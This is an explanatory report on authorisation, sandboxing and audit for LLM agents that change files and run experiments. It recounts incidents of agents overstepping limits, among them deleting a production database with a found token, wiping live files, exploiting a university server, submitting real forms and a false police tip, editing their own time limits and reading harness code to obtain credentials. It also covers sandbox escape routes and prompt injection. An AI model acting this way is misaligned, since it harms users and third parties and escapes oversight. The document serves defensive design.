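# Authorisation, limits and audit for LLM agents that run experiments and change files

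## What it means for an agent to act outside its authority

An LLM agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, reading the result of each action before requesting the next. Such agents now edit source code, manage data and run laboratory instruments, often for hours without a person watching. An agent acts outside its authority when it does something that no responsible person authorised for the task, regardless of whether the action does harm or the task gets done. Computer security has dealt with a version of this problem for half a century, in deciding which programs may access which files. Agents make the problem harder because people give them tasks in ordinary language and seldom list what is off limits.

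### The path of a tool call

A language model only writes text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a harness that sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions in it, returns the results and repeats until the work is done. Each action begins as a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a file to edit and the new lines. Joshi treats the model as untrusted and calls its reply "a request, not a decision".

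When an agent makes a call to edit a file, the harness applies its permission rules. In the auto mode of Claude Code, a coding agent, the call then falls into one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. The first tier allows file reads and searches, since they cannot change anything, and most actions that the user has chosen always to allow. The second allows edits inside the project folder. In the third, another model checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder, and can block them. If the harness runs commands in a sandbox that limits which files, networks and processes they can reach, the operating system may still refuse a call that has passed these checks.

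That last layer matters because a rule about tool calls does not apply to the processes that a call starts. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides from the University of Texas, gives the example of a rule that stops the agent's file-reading tool from opening a folder of secret keys. A shell command can still print a file from that folder. A path inside the project may also be a link to a payroll folder outside it, so the software has to follow the link before it checks whether the target is inside the project.

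The path to an instrument is longer. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, let an agent choose measurements on a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. The aim was to find the best oxidant for making a dye. The agent had no direct connection to the instrument, and every request to inject a sample went through four checks:

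1. On the laboratory server, the agent's own process checks the arguments, the emergency stop, the limits that a researcher approved for the campaign, and whether a researcher has switched execution on.
2. The backend confirms that the request stays within the researcher's project and that the sample exists, then records the measurement as submitted.
3. A service on the instrument's computer claims the instrument. It refuses if the method is not on the approved list, the queue is full or someone else is using the machine.
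4. The software polls the instrument's status at once to catch a failed launch, while the laboratory's safety interlocks stay in force.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main room, and the checks refused or deferred 12 requests. The server stopped nine of these, and the service on the instrument's computer stopped the other three. In one case, the agent tried to submit an injection before the researcher had enabled execution; after the refusal, it posted the request for the researcher to review. Most of the others were duplicates or conflicts over the instrument. So the checks worked in real operation, but with an agent that adjusted when refused, and nobody needed to use the emergency stop.

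A gate can also check the code that an agent writes. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter between the agent and the control system of a trapped-ion physics experiment. A call goes through only with a token that matches its exact contents. To issue a token automatically, the filter runs the agent's script in a simulation of the hardware and compares each voltage, frequency and pulse with preset limits. If the script uses a device for which the operator has set no limits, the filter blocks the call and passes it to a person.

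### Scope

Each of these refusals presupposes a statement of what the agent may do. That statement is the scope of the task, and it can take the form of a set of permitted combinations:

S ⊆ Actors × Actions × Resources × Conditions

A request is in scope if its combination of actor, action, resource and conditions belongs to S. Cedar, a policy engine that applications call to decide such requests, uses the same four parts: "Can this principal take this action on this resource in this context?" (A principal is whoever or whatever holds permissions.) In the dye campaign, the actor was the agent working for the project's owner, the action was an injection, and the resources were the allowed wells on a 28-well plate. The conditions included the instrument method, the injection volume and the number of injections left. Changing one element, such as the volume, puts the request out of scope.

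Some conditions require the gate to count the agent's actions. *Agenra* (2026) presents a permission language in which the user and the application each set a limit. If the user permits two messages and the application permits one, the gate rejects the second message.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of this kind to define the failure. An action is overeager if it is outside the authorised set and either changes something or reads from a list of sensitive places, such as a folder of keys. The authorised set includes whatever the user's request permits "explicitly or implicitly", and most of the difficulty is in deciding what a request permits implicitly.

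### What the agent can do, what it may do, and what the person meant

An agent *can* do whatever the harness, the operating system and its account let it do, but it *may* do only what is in scope. The person who gave the task might have *meant* something different from either.

Qu and colleagues illustrate the difference between what an agent can do and what it is authorised to do with a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two were trash, two belonged to the project, and one was a backup holding the only copy of the production credentials. The agent's account could delete all five, but the request was meant to cover only the two trash files. Three of the four coding agents they tested destroyed the backup. A sandbox around the folder would not have helped, because the backup was inside it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) calls such a case "a permission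 failure inside an intact sandbox". *SNARE* (2026), a later study of the same behaviour, points out that any step can exceed the agent's authorisation while the task still passes as complete.

Writing down an agent's scope changes its behaviour considerably. When Qu and colleagues removed only the paragraph stating what the user consented to, Claude Code's rate of overeager runs rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. They conclude that the paragraph affects what is being measured, because an agent that has it can check its actions against the text and no longer has to infer the boundary. The result also suggests that many of these agents respect a stated limit but are bad at guessing an unstated one.

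An explicit prohibition does not stop every model from bypassing a protection. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, continued real coding sessions with a simulated user and placed a write-protected file in the agent's way. When the project's instruction file explicitly prohibited bypassing the protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so altogether, but Kimi K3 continued. In other audits, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions, and Kimi K3 treated these as instructions to change something at roughly twice the rate of the next-highest model.

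A researcher may also want an agent to do more than they have formally approved. About 20 minutes after approving the dye campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. The campaign needed only 20 injections in the end, but after the change the software was enforcing a limit that was never formally approved. Liu and colleagues list this as a weakness of their design.

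### Identity, authority and the default answer

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting a principal access to certain information. These definitions still apply to agents, where authentication establishes who or what is sending a request and authorisation determines whether that sender may take a particular action at that time.

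Another of Lim and Neo's audits shows that an agent can authenticate successfully without being authorised to act. The user asks the agent to upload some code, the server rejects the agent's credential, and a colleague's valid credential is in a nearby file. If the agent uses that credential, authentication succeeds because the credential is genuine, but the colleague never authorised the upload. The models used the colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 of every 100 audits. In a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the US standards institute NIST sought comment on questions including how to tie an agent's identity to a person's and how an agent could prove its authority for one specific action.

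Agents often run under their user's account. When a program tries to open a file by name, the operating system checks whether the program's account may open it. It doesn't consider the program's task, so an agent with one spreadsheet to summarise can open every file its user can. Security researchers use the term "ambient authority" for power that a program has merely because of the account it runs under. The main alternative is a capability, an unforgeable token that names one resource and the actions permitted on it.

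Saltzer and Schroeder also proposed eight design principles. Levchenko was still teaching them from the original pages four decades later (*Principles*, 2017). Two of them apply directly to agents. *Least privilege* means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. For agents, that set is hard to know in advance. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish it when the actions an agent will need "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

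The principle of *fail-safe defaults* is that a system should deny access unless a rule explicitly permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate request fails and a user complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition lets through a request that should have been blocked, and in normal use nobody may notice. The Texas slides show the opposite approach in the instructor's own settings, which allow every shell command except about 20 known to be disastrous. He warns students against copying these settings because such a list cannot stop a command it does not match.

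Cedar refuses requests by default, but it skips any policy that produces an error so that one faulty rule does not shut down a whole application. If a prohibition produces an error, Cedar ignores it, and a matching permission can then let the request through. A fail-closed gate is stricter because it refuses whenever a rule is missing, a check fails or a checker cannot be reached.

Massacci, a security researcher at the University of Trento, observes that the principle tacitly assumes that denying access leaves the system in a safe state. This is usually true for files but may not be in a laboratory. For example, a gate that loses contact with its policy server might refuse a request to switch off a heater.

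### Four causes

Anthropic's engineers distinguish four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to serve it, but does more than the user would approve. In one test in *SNARE*, four coding agents were asked only to migrate an old database to a new schema. All four opened stored credentials directly, which the job did not require.

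An agent can act outside its authority through an *honest mistake*, by misjudging what its action will affect. It might delete a folder of chromatograms because it takes them for its own scratch copies, when the folder holds the group's only raw data.

An agent can act outside its authority when instructions planted in a file, web page or tool result redirect it, an attack known as prompt injection. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes a test in which a small model had to read inventory.csv and summarise it. The retrieved text included an instruction to read payroll.csv, and the model requested that file. The request succeeded when the model had a broad credential, but the server refused it when the model had permission to read only inventory.csv.

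An agent can act outside its authority because it is pursuing a goal that its user does not share. It might, for example, discard unfavourable runs because it prefers one result to another. Anthropic's engineers wrote that they were not then seeing this in practice, though they test each new model for it.

The cause of an unauthorised action makes no difference to a gate, and Anthropic's remedy in all four cases is to block the action. The cause matters more for safeguards that rely on the agent's cooperation. A clearer instruction may restrain an overeager agent, but there is little reason to expect it to restrain one that is following an attacker's instructions or pursuing a hidden aim.

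### Why experiments are different

An experiment can go wrong even if the agent damages no files. Suppose the agent in the dye campaign had switched the measure of success from product formed to starting material consumed. The wells with hypochlorite used up nearly all their starting material, but the best of them gave less than a tenth of the product signal of the best permanganate well. The new measure would have favoured poor conditions, even though every injection used an approved method and stayed within budget. This is a good reason to include the measure in the limits that a researcher approves, as Liu and colleagues did.

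An agent can also change the conclusion of a data analysis through edits it is allowed to make. If it moves records from the held-out test set into the training set, the model scores well on examples it has already seen. If it raises the threshold for what counts as a signal, an inconvenient compound drops out of the results. Both can be one-line edits inside the project folder, and Anthropic's auto mode lets such edits pass without a classifier check because people can review them later through version control. That is reasonable for ordinary code, but in an experiment it works only if someone reads the change and recognises how it affects the conclusion.

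Laboratory gates mostly do not address this problem. The filter described by Wang and colleagues is meant only to protect hardware, not to judge whether an experiment makes sense. The gate in *LabEvolver* (2026), a system for wet-lab agents, goes further and checks each action against the progress of the experiment and physical feasibility. For example, it stops a robot arm from picking up a pH meter while the arm still holds a test tube. It would still allow an experiment with a badly chosen threshold, provided that each movement was feasible and came in the right order.

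Each condition in the dye screen had a single well holding 0.2 mL of sample. Two wells ended the campaign without usable data, probably because the sample transfer had failed. Version control can restore a file exactly, but it cannot restore a used sample, and a fresh one made to the same recipe is a new experiment. *PUDA* (2026), a harness for automated laboratories, therefore provides for human approval before commands that heat a reactor or consume samples.

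People who build and study these systems disagree about what the main protection should be. Some would sandbox the agent, so that the operating system limits what it can reach, whatever it attempts. Others would grant each task a short list of actions on named resources and refuse everything else. A third group would have a person or a second model judge each consequential action in context before it runs. A fourth would start by making everyone who commands an agent or an instrument prove who they are. A fifth would rely on complete records that the agent cannot alter and on changes that people can undo.

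## Recorded cases of agents exceeding what they were asked to do

The best-known cases of agents exceeding their authority come from a research prototype, a small software company, one developer's computer and an AI company's own tests. In each case, the agent did something nobody had asked for, and the software around it did not block the action.

### A research agent that tried to extend its time limit

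In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners published *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to automate a whole machine-learning study. The system used a language model to propose an idea, edit a small working experiment to test it, run the experiment and write a paper. People supplied the starting code and limited how long an experiment could run.

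The agent's job required it to edit the experiment's code. It also worked with very little sandboxing, so its code could start new processes and fill the disk. When some experiments ran over their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote code that relaunched itself, and Python processes multiplied until a person stepped in. In a third, it saved a copy of the model after every training step, which took up nearly a terabyte.

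The harm was limited to some wasted computing and storage. The system lacked limits that the agent could not edit, and Lu and colleagues recommended running it in a container with restricted internet access and a cap on storage. They also saw an advantage in the agent's freedom, because when they forgot to create an output folder in one of the templates, the agent noticed the error and fixed it. That fix and the longer time limit were both edits to experiment code, so a rule that allows or forbids all such edits would treat them alike.

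These are anecdotes from a two-year-old system, and researchers have since measured how often newer agents tamper with the code that scores them. The case is still useful because the agent needed only its ordinary working permissions to try to get around a limit on its own work.

### A production database deleted during a staging task

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before release, when it encountered a credential mismatch. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, the agent set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

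Nobody had given the agent authority over the production database. It found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, which deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume within nine seconds.

The two companies disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens that cover only one workspace or one project, and says that a project token can be narrowed to one environment. Railway concedes that its token creation process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.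 None of the listed tokens is limited to one kind of operation, so if the domains belonged to the production service, as customer-facing domains usually do, even a token limited to the production environment could probably have deleted its database.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and its founder spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. According to Abdelwahab, Railway later recovered all the data.

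The missing control was on Railway's server, which checked that the token was genuine and then carried out the deletion. Railway's dashboard held deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind, but deletions through its API were immediate and permanent. Railway's staff knew this, and an employee had explained it in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, after another customer lost a volume on 13 April. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API only after the PocketOS incident (*Changelog #0288*, 2026).

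Press coverage focused mostly on the agent's "confession". When its user asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is the real reason. It is better evidence that the agent had been given the rules. One rule prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane confirms that the rules match Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's, and concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

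### A cleanup script that followed links out of a test copy

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to repair the software he used to analyse historical stock-options data. He told it to work on copies of the relevant files and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The eleventh involved replacing an old test copy of the files, called a mirror, with a fresh one.

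The agent's commands ran on the developer's own computer, with enough power to delete his live files as well as the copies. The old mirror also contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location. These ones pointed back to the live files. A cleanup that does not check for junctions can then go wrong as follows:

1. The script lists everything in the mirror, deletes the files and opens each subfolder to do the same there.
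2. When it opens a junction, Windows takes it to the live folder. The path still begins with the mirror's name, so the files appear to belong to the mirror.
3. The script deletes them, and Windows allows it because the account has permission to delete them.

The model read the instruction to leave the originals alone, so the instruction could influence the script it wrote. Once the script was running, only its code and the Windows permissions determined what it could delete, and neither enforced the instruction. The agent may well have been trying to comply, since deleting an old copy is consistent with leaving the originals alone. Asking the developer first might not have helped, because he would probably have approved deleting the old mirror.

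The script deleted about 55,550 files in just over 100 seconds. Around 7,300 were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were live. At roughly 500 files a second, a person watching the screen would have had little chance to intervene. The script also deleted the store where Git, the version-control system, keeps the contents of past versions, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files.

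Commenters on Reddit, where the developer described the incident, mostly blamed him for not keeping a copy on a remote server. A remote copy would have let him recover the files, since version control is no protection when the agent can delete its history, but it would not have prevented the deletion. Running the script under an account that could only read the live files would have prevented it, because Windows would have refused to delete them. These details come from the developer's own post, which has since been deleted.

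### Tests that reached real organisations

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers a wider range of behaviour. The company's models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data restricted by a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

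During one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview tried to run a scientific analysis with a public tool on a university's website, but the tool returned an error. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model, which had the same access as any other visitor, then found a flaw in the university's server, used it to run commands there and completed the calculation. No one has reported any damage, but the university had offered visitors only the tool, not the use of its server. Fixing the flaw or limiting the sites that the test could reach would have prevented this. The result might have been scientifically correct, so someone who checked only the answer could easily have missed how the model got it.

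In another test, an unreleased research model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that the model then went to the real website and submitted the form there. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to complete a form but stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The burden on the agencies seems to have been small. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department and that nobody processed them. The article does not connect them to either test. A network rule that blocked submissions to real government sites would have stopped both models.

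The false police tip came from a much looser task, in which Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, among other things, but not submitting forms. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description near a street listed on the page, although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic, after reading the transcript, thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

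The police found the tip marked as spam in the site's records. It had never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Two controls were missing: refusal by default, which would have stopped the form submission even though the instructions did not mention it, and monitoring that would have caught the submission within days. Anthropic ended the automated test and added a validation step for future ones. ITmedia reports that the company also cut off internet access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring work.

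### An obstacle, power within reach and no refusal

| Case | What got in the agent's way | Power within its reach | What carried out the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | A time limit | Editing the experiment's code | The computer running the experiment |
| PocketOS | A credential mismatch | A token that could delete production volumes | Railway's server |
| 48,218 files | Nothing reported | An account that could delete live files | Windows |
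| University server | A tool that returned an error | Internet access and a flaw in the server | The university's server |
| Practice form | A practice copy that was unavailable | A route to the real website | The government website |
| Police tip | Nothing reported | A public form | The police website |

Four of the six cases began with an obstacle. Anthropic uses the term "persistence" for cases where Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026). The company says that most of the behaviour it reported is of this kind and that it is changing its training to reduce it. Training a model to stop at obstacles would probably not have saved the 48,218 files or prevented the police tip, because the agent met no obstacle in those cases.

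Every agent could do more than its task required, but for different reasons. The AI Scientist needed to edit code to do its job. The PocketOS token had been left in a file. The developer's agent could delete his live files because nobody had restricted its account. The police form was open to anyone. Search Engine Journal describes two further cases in which Claude Mythos 5 obtained normally paid data using access tokens that public websites give to every visitor. Removing stray credentials from a developer's machine is worthwhile, but it would have prevented only the PocketOS deletion.

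The systems that carried out these actions mostly could not detect that the actions were unauthorised. Railway's server received the same request it would have received if PocketOS's founder had wanted to delete the volume. A server can refuse such a request if the token does not permit deletion, or hold it until a person confirms. Otherwise, the request has to be refused on the agent's side, where software can compare it with the task.

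In several of these cases, a written instruction was the only safeguard against the harmful action. Crane cites an earlier incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. TechRadar reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave an agent access to her email in February 2026 after it had behaved well on a small test inbox. The agent began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued after she told it to stop.

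### Why incident lists do not give a rate

These cases show that agents can exceed their authority in ordinary work, but not how often they do. Suppose that agents run N tasks, that an agent exceeds its authority on a fraction p of them, and that people notice and report a fraction d of those. The number of cases on a list will then be about

k = N × p × d

A list of incidents gives the number of recorded cases, but anyone deciding whether to trust an agent with an experiment needs to know how likely it is to exceed what it was asked to do. Estimating that probability also requires the number of tasks agents have run and the fraction of incidents that are detected and reported, and the list includes neither. Ten reports could come from ten thousand tasks or from ten billion.

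People probably report only a small share of these cases. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip in its own records. A refused attempt harms no one, so the 12 requests that the checks refused or deferred in the dye campaign would not appear on any list of incidents. The share may now be rising. On the day of Anthropic's report, US officials said they were requiring AI companies to notify the parties affected by incidents involving their models, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The lists could therefore grow even if agents behave as before.

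Entries can also omit later developments. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a public incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, lists the harm as a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". It does not mention that Railway recovered the data.

Even a company with complete records gets very different incident rates depending on which transcripts it counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, or one in 47,000. That search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, so the four incidents work out at about one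 in 120 million.

Neither figure is an estimate of the risk in ordinary use. The smaller search covered tests in which the model was assigned to attack computer systems, and all four incidents happened because a supposedly isolated test was mistakenly connected to the internet. The larger search included a great many runs with no sign of internet access, since its first stage flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review.

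Controlled tests provide better evidence because researchers know how many tasks they ran and can inspect each one. But agents may behave differently in tests than in real work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in deployment. All six did worse in the tests, so their test results would have overstated how often they failed in deployment.

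The difference seems to depend on what a model takes the test to measure. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. When Hsu and Arnesen told it what the evaluation was measuring, its performance changed substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. A failure rate from a test can therefore show which of two safeguards works better under the same conditions, but it poorly predicts how many incidents a laboratory will have in a year.

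## The case for confining the agent to a sandbox

People who favour sandboxing assume that nobody can reliably predict what an agent will do, so they limit what it can reach and let it work freely inside those limits. Anthropic's engineers describe this as supervising what the agent can do instead of what it does. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, says that the user trusts enforced limits and not just the agent's intentions.

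Microsoft came to favour confining agents to a sandbox after a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud services and can change production systems. Its engineers now assume that the agent will eventually do whatever its environment permits, either by mistake or because someone planted instructions in a log. They point out that a hallucinated command and an injected one are identical by the time they run, so a limit on what the agent can reach applies to both.

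A sandbox also restricts the processes that a command starts, whereas rules about tool calls do not. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends enforcing limits in the operating system. Checking the text of a command can also fail to show what it will do. The CyberSec Guru describes an agent's deletion command that contained a variable, `$1`. The safety software checked the command as written and allowed it, but at run time the command became one to delete everything on the system.

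Sandboxing interrupts users less often. Without a sandbox, Claude Code asks before most changes and commands, and people who click "approve" all day may stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. It doesn't say how many users or tasks that figure covers, and the figure doesn't measure accidents avoided. It does show that most of the agent's actions fell within the sandbox's limits, which leaves people more time to review the requests that don't.

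### How the operating system limits files

A program can write to a disk only by making a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. This is true of every process, however it started, so the kernel is a good place to enforce a limit.

On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command with its own view of the file system. Each mount in that view makes a folder appear at a certain path, either read-only or writable. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, gives the core of the command that Codex runs:

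`bwrap --ro-bind / / --bind $CWD $CWD`

The first part mounts the whole disk in its usual place, but read-only. The second mounts the current project folder on top of it as writable. Further mounts can make parts of the project read-only again. Any process the command starts gets the same view of the disk.

Suppose an agent is analysing chromatograms in a project folder, and its script tries to save a summary in the user's home folder:

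1. The harness starts the script through bubblewrap, so the project is writable and the home folder is read-only.
2. The script asks the kernel to create the summary file.
3. The kernel finds that the path is on a read-only mount and returns the error "Read-only file system". Nothing on the disk changes.
4. The script fails, and the harness gives the agent the error as the result of its tool call.

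The agent can then save the file in the project instead. In Claude Code it can also ask to run the command again outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, this retry needs approval from a person, a classifier or nobody, depending on the permission mode. If the user has already allowed commands of that kind, the retry runs without a prompt. Anyone who wants the sandbox to be a firm limit should turn retries off in the settings.

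Linux has two other mechanisms for this purpose. A process can use Landlock to give up access to all files except those on a list, and any processes it starts inherit this limit. Seccomp filters system calls and can block those that open network connections. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described Codex using both. OpenAI's *Permissions* now lists bubblewrap and seccomp as the main mechanisms, with Landlock as a fallback for compatibility.

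On macOS, both products use the built-in Seatbelt sandbox. The harness writes a profile of permitted operations and runs the command under it. The command works with the ordinary file system, but the kernel checks each operation against the profile and returns "Operation not permitted" for any that isn't allowed.

### Containers, virtual machines and limits on resources

A container gives a program its own files and network connections but shares the host machine's kernel. Bubblewrap and Seatbelt also share the host's kernel. NVIDIA's security team warns that code inside any of them could exploit a kernel flaw and take over the whole computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who breaks it still has to get through the virtualisation layer. Microsoft chose microVMs, small virtual machines that start quickly, for this reason. gVisor, which falls between containers and virtual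 machines, handles system calls in a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic uses it for Claude.ai.

For an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake, a container is probably as good as a virtual machine, because the mistake doesn't involve a kernel flaw. The virtual machine's stronger boundary matters if the agent might look for a way out. That is more plausible than it was, because Claude Mythos Preview found and used a flaw in a university's server when a public tool failed.

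Limits on file access do not stop an agent from using up the machine's memory or storage. The AI Scientist's runaway Python processes and its terabyte of saved models both came from code it was allowed to run. Linux can put a command and its descendants in a control group with caps on memory and the number of processes. If the group exceeds the memory cap, the kernel kills a process in it, and if the group reaches the process cap, it cannot start another. A virtual disk of fixed size limits storage, and a timer outside the sandbox can end a command that runs too long. The timer has to be outside because the AI Scientist tried to extend its time limit by editing the code that set it.

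Building one's own sandbox can be dangerous. In August 2026 a developer who was tired of agents filling his disk with temporary files asked Claude Fable to build a sandbox that would give each agent a disposable share of the space. *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026) reports that the agent tested the sandbox by running a deletion command on his home directory. The sandbox didn't work, and he lost everything in the directory. Anthropic suggests asking the agent to create an empty file in the home directory instead, which is much safer because the user only has to delete that file if the sandbox fails.

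### How a proxy limits the network

Network limits work by removing every route out except one. In Claude Code's case the remaining route leads to a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others. It runs on the user's machine but outside the sandbox. A script that tries to upload an image to an unlisted website gets this far:

1. Claude Code starts the script with no direct connection to the network. It also sets variables that direct programs to the proxy.
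2. The script's upload tool reads those variables and asks the proxy to connect to the website.
3. The proxy compares the hostname with its lists of allowed and denied hosts. The list of allowed hosts starts out empty. In the ordinary mode a person decides about a new host, and in strict mode the proxy refuses at once with a 403 error.
4. The upload fails before any of the image reaches the website, and Claude Code names the blocked host in the result that the agent reads.

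A program that ignores the variables tries to connect directly and receives an error such as "Network is unreachable". This also stops most database drivers and plain SSH from connecting, even to hosts the user has allowed.

The proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the hostname that the program supplies, and by default it does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might therefore reach a different host from the one it named. A broad entry on the list of allowed hosts is a simpler problem, because once github.com is listed, an agent can send data to any repository there that accepts it.

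A sandbox needs both file limits and network limits, because neither is enough alone. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost the whole disk, including credential files. If the network were open, an agent under an attacker's influence could send the user's SSH keys anywhere. If the network were closed but the agent could write to any file, it could add a line to a shell startup file. The user's next terminal would run that line outside the sandbox, with full internet access.

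Some files inside the project create the same risk. A project can contain hooks, which are commands that Git or the agent's harness runs automatically, often outside the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends blocking an agent from changing its own configuration files, even with a user's approval, and having users edit them by hand. Claude Code's sandbox blocks shell commands from writing to these files and allows no exceptions while file isolation is on.

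### Keeping the harness and the credentials outside

Microsoft's first design put the harness, the credentials and the code the model wrote on one machine, as coding assistants usually do. During an early test, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read the harness's source code, worked out the login procedure, prompted a researcher to complete it and saved the new tokens to its own files. The harness was supposed to control the agent's authority, but the agent could read the harness's code and do that job itself. A better check inside the harness would not have solved this, because code on the same machine could modify or disable the check.

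In the new design, the harness runs in a separate trusted environment and communicates through a narrow interface with each agent's microVM, which holds the agent's code and tools. Inside the microVM, the agent can freely install packages and start processes. Outgoing connections are blocked by default at a boundary the agent cannot change. This addresses another of Microsoft's incidents, in which an agent with no tool for reading images sent a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service. The network allowed the connection even though the prompt had prohibited it.

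The tools in the microVM still have to log in to GitHub and Azure. If their tokens are also in the microVM, a list of allowed hosts offers little protection, because the agent must be able to reach the services where a stolen token would be useful. So Microsoft gives each tool a handle, a string that is useless on its own. When Git pushes code, it sends the handle to a proxy at the boundary. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to this tool call, repository and operation, and that nobody has used it before. If these checks pass, the proxy adds a short-lived credential to the request, so the credential never enters the microVM.

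Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar change to the company's hosted agent service. Before the change, an attacker could obtain the tokens just by getting Claude to read its own container's settings. The engineers considered issuing narrower tokens, but that would have meant assuming the model couldn't do much with them, and they expected such assumptions to go out of date. The separation also cut the median time to first output by roughly 60%, because a session no longer had to wait for a container it might not need.

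Keeping the platform's credentials out of the sandbox does not remove the ones that people leave in their files. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file. In a similar case at Microsoft, an agent found a customer's credential in a code repository, repeated it in its report and stored it in memory with a reminder to leave it alone. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them.

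Microsoft's remaining incident fits this view least well. An agent had to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent went ahead because its memory held a similar case in which the shutdown had been safe. It was authorised to shut the machine down and used a permitted route. A sandbox could have prevented this only by removing an ability the job required. Microsoft currently requires a person to approve every change to production.

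### What the current products cover

The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex use much the same technology but set different defaults. The comparison below is based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and OpenAI's from mid-2026, including *Agent approvals & security*.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
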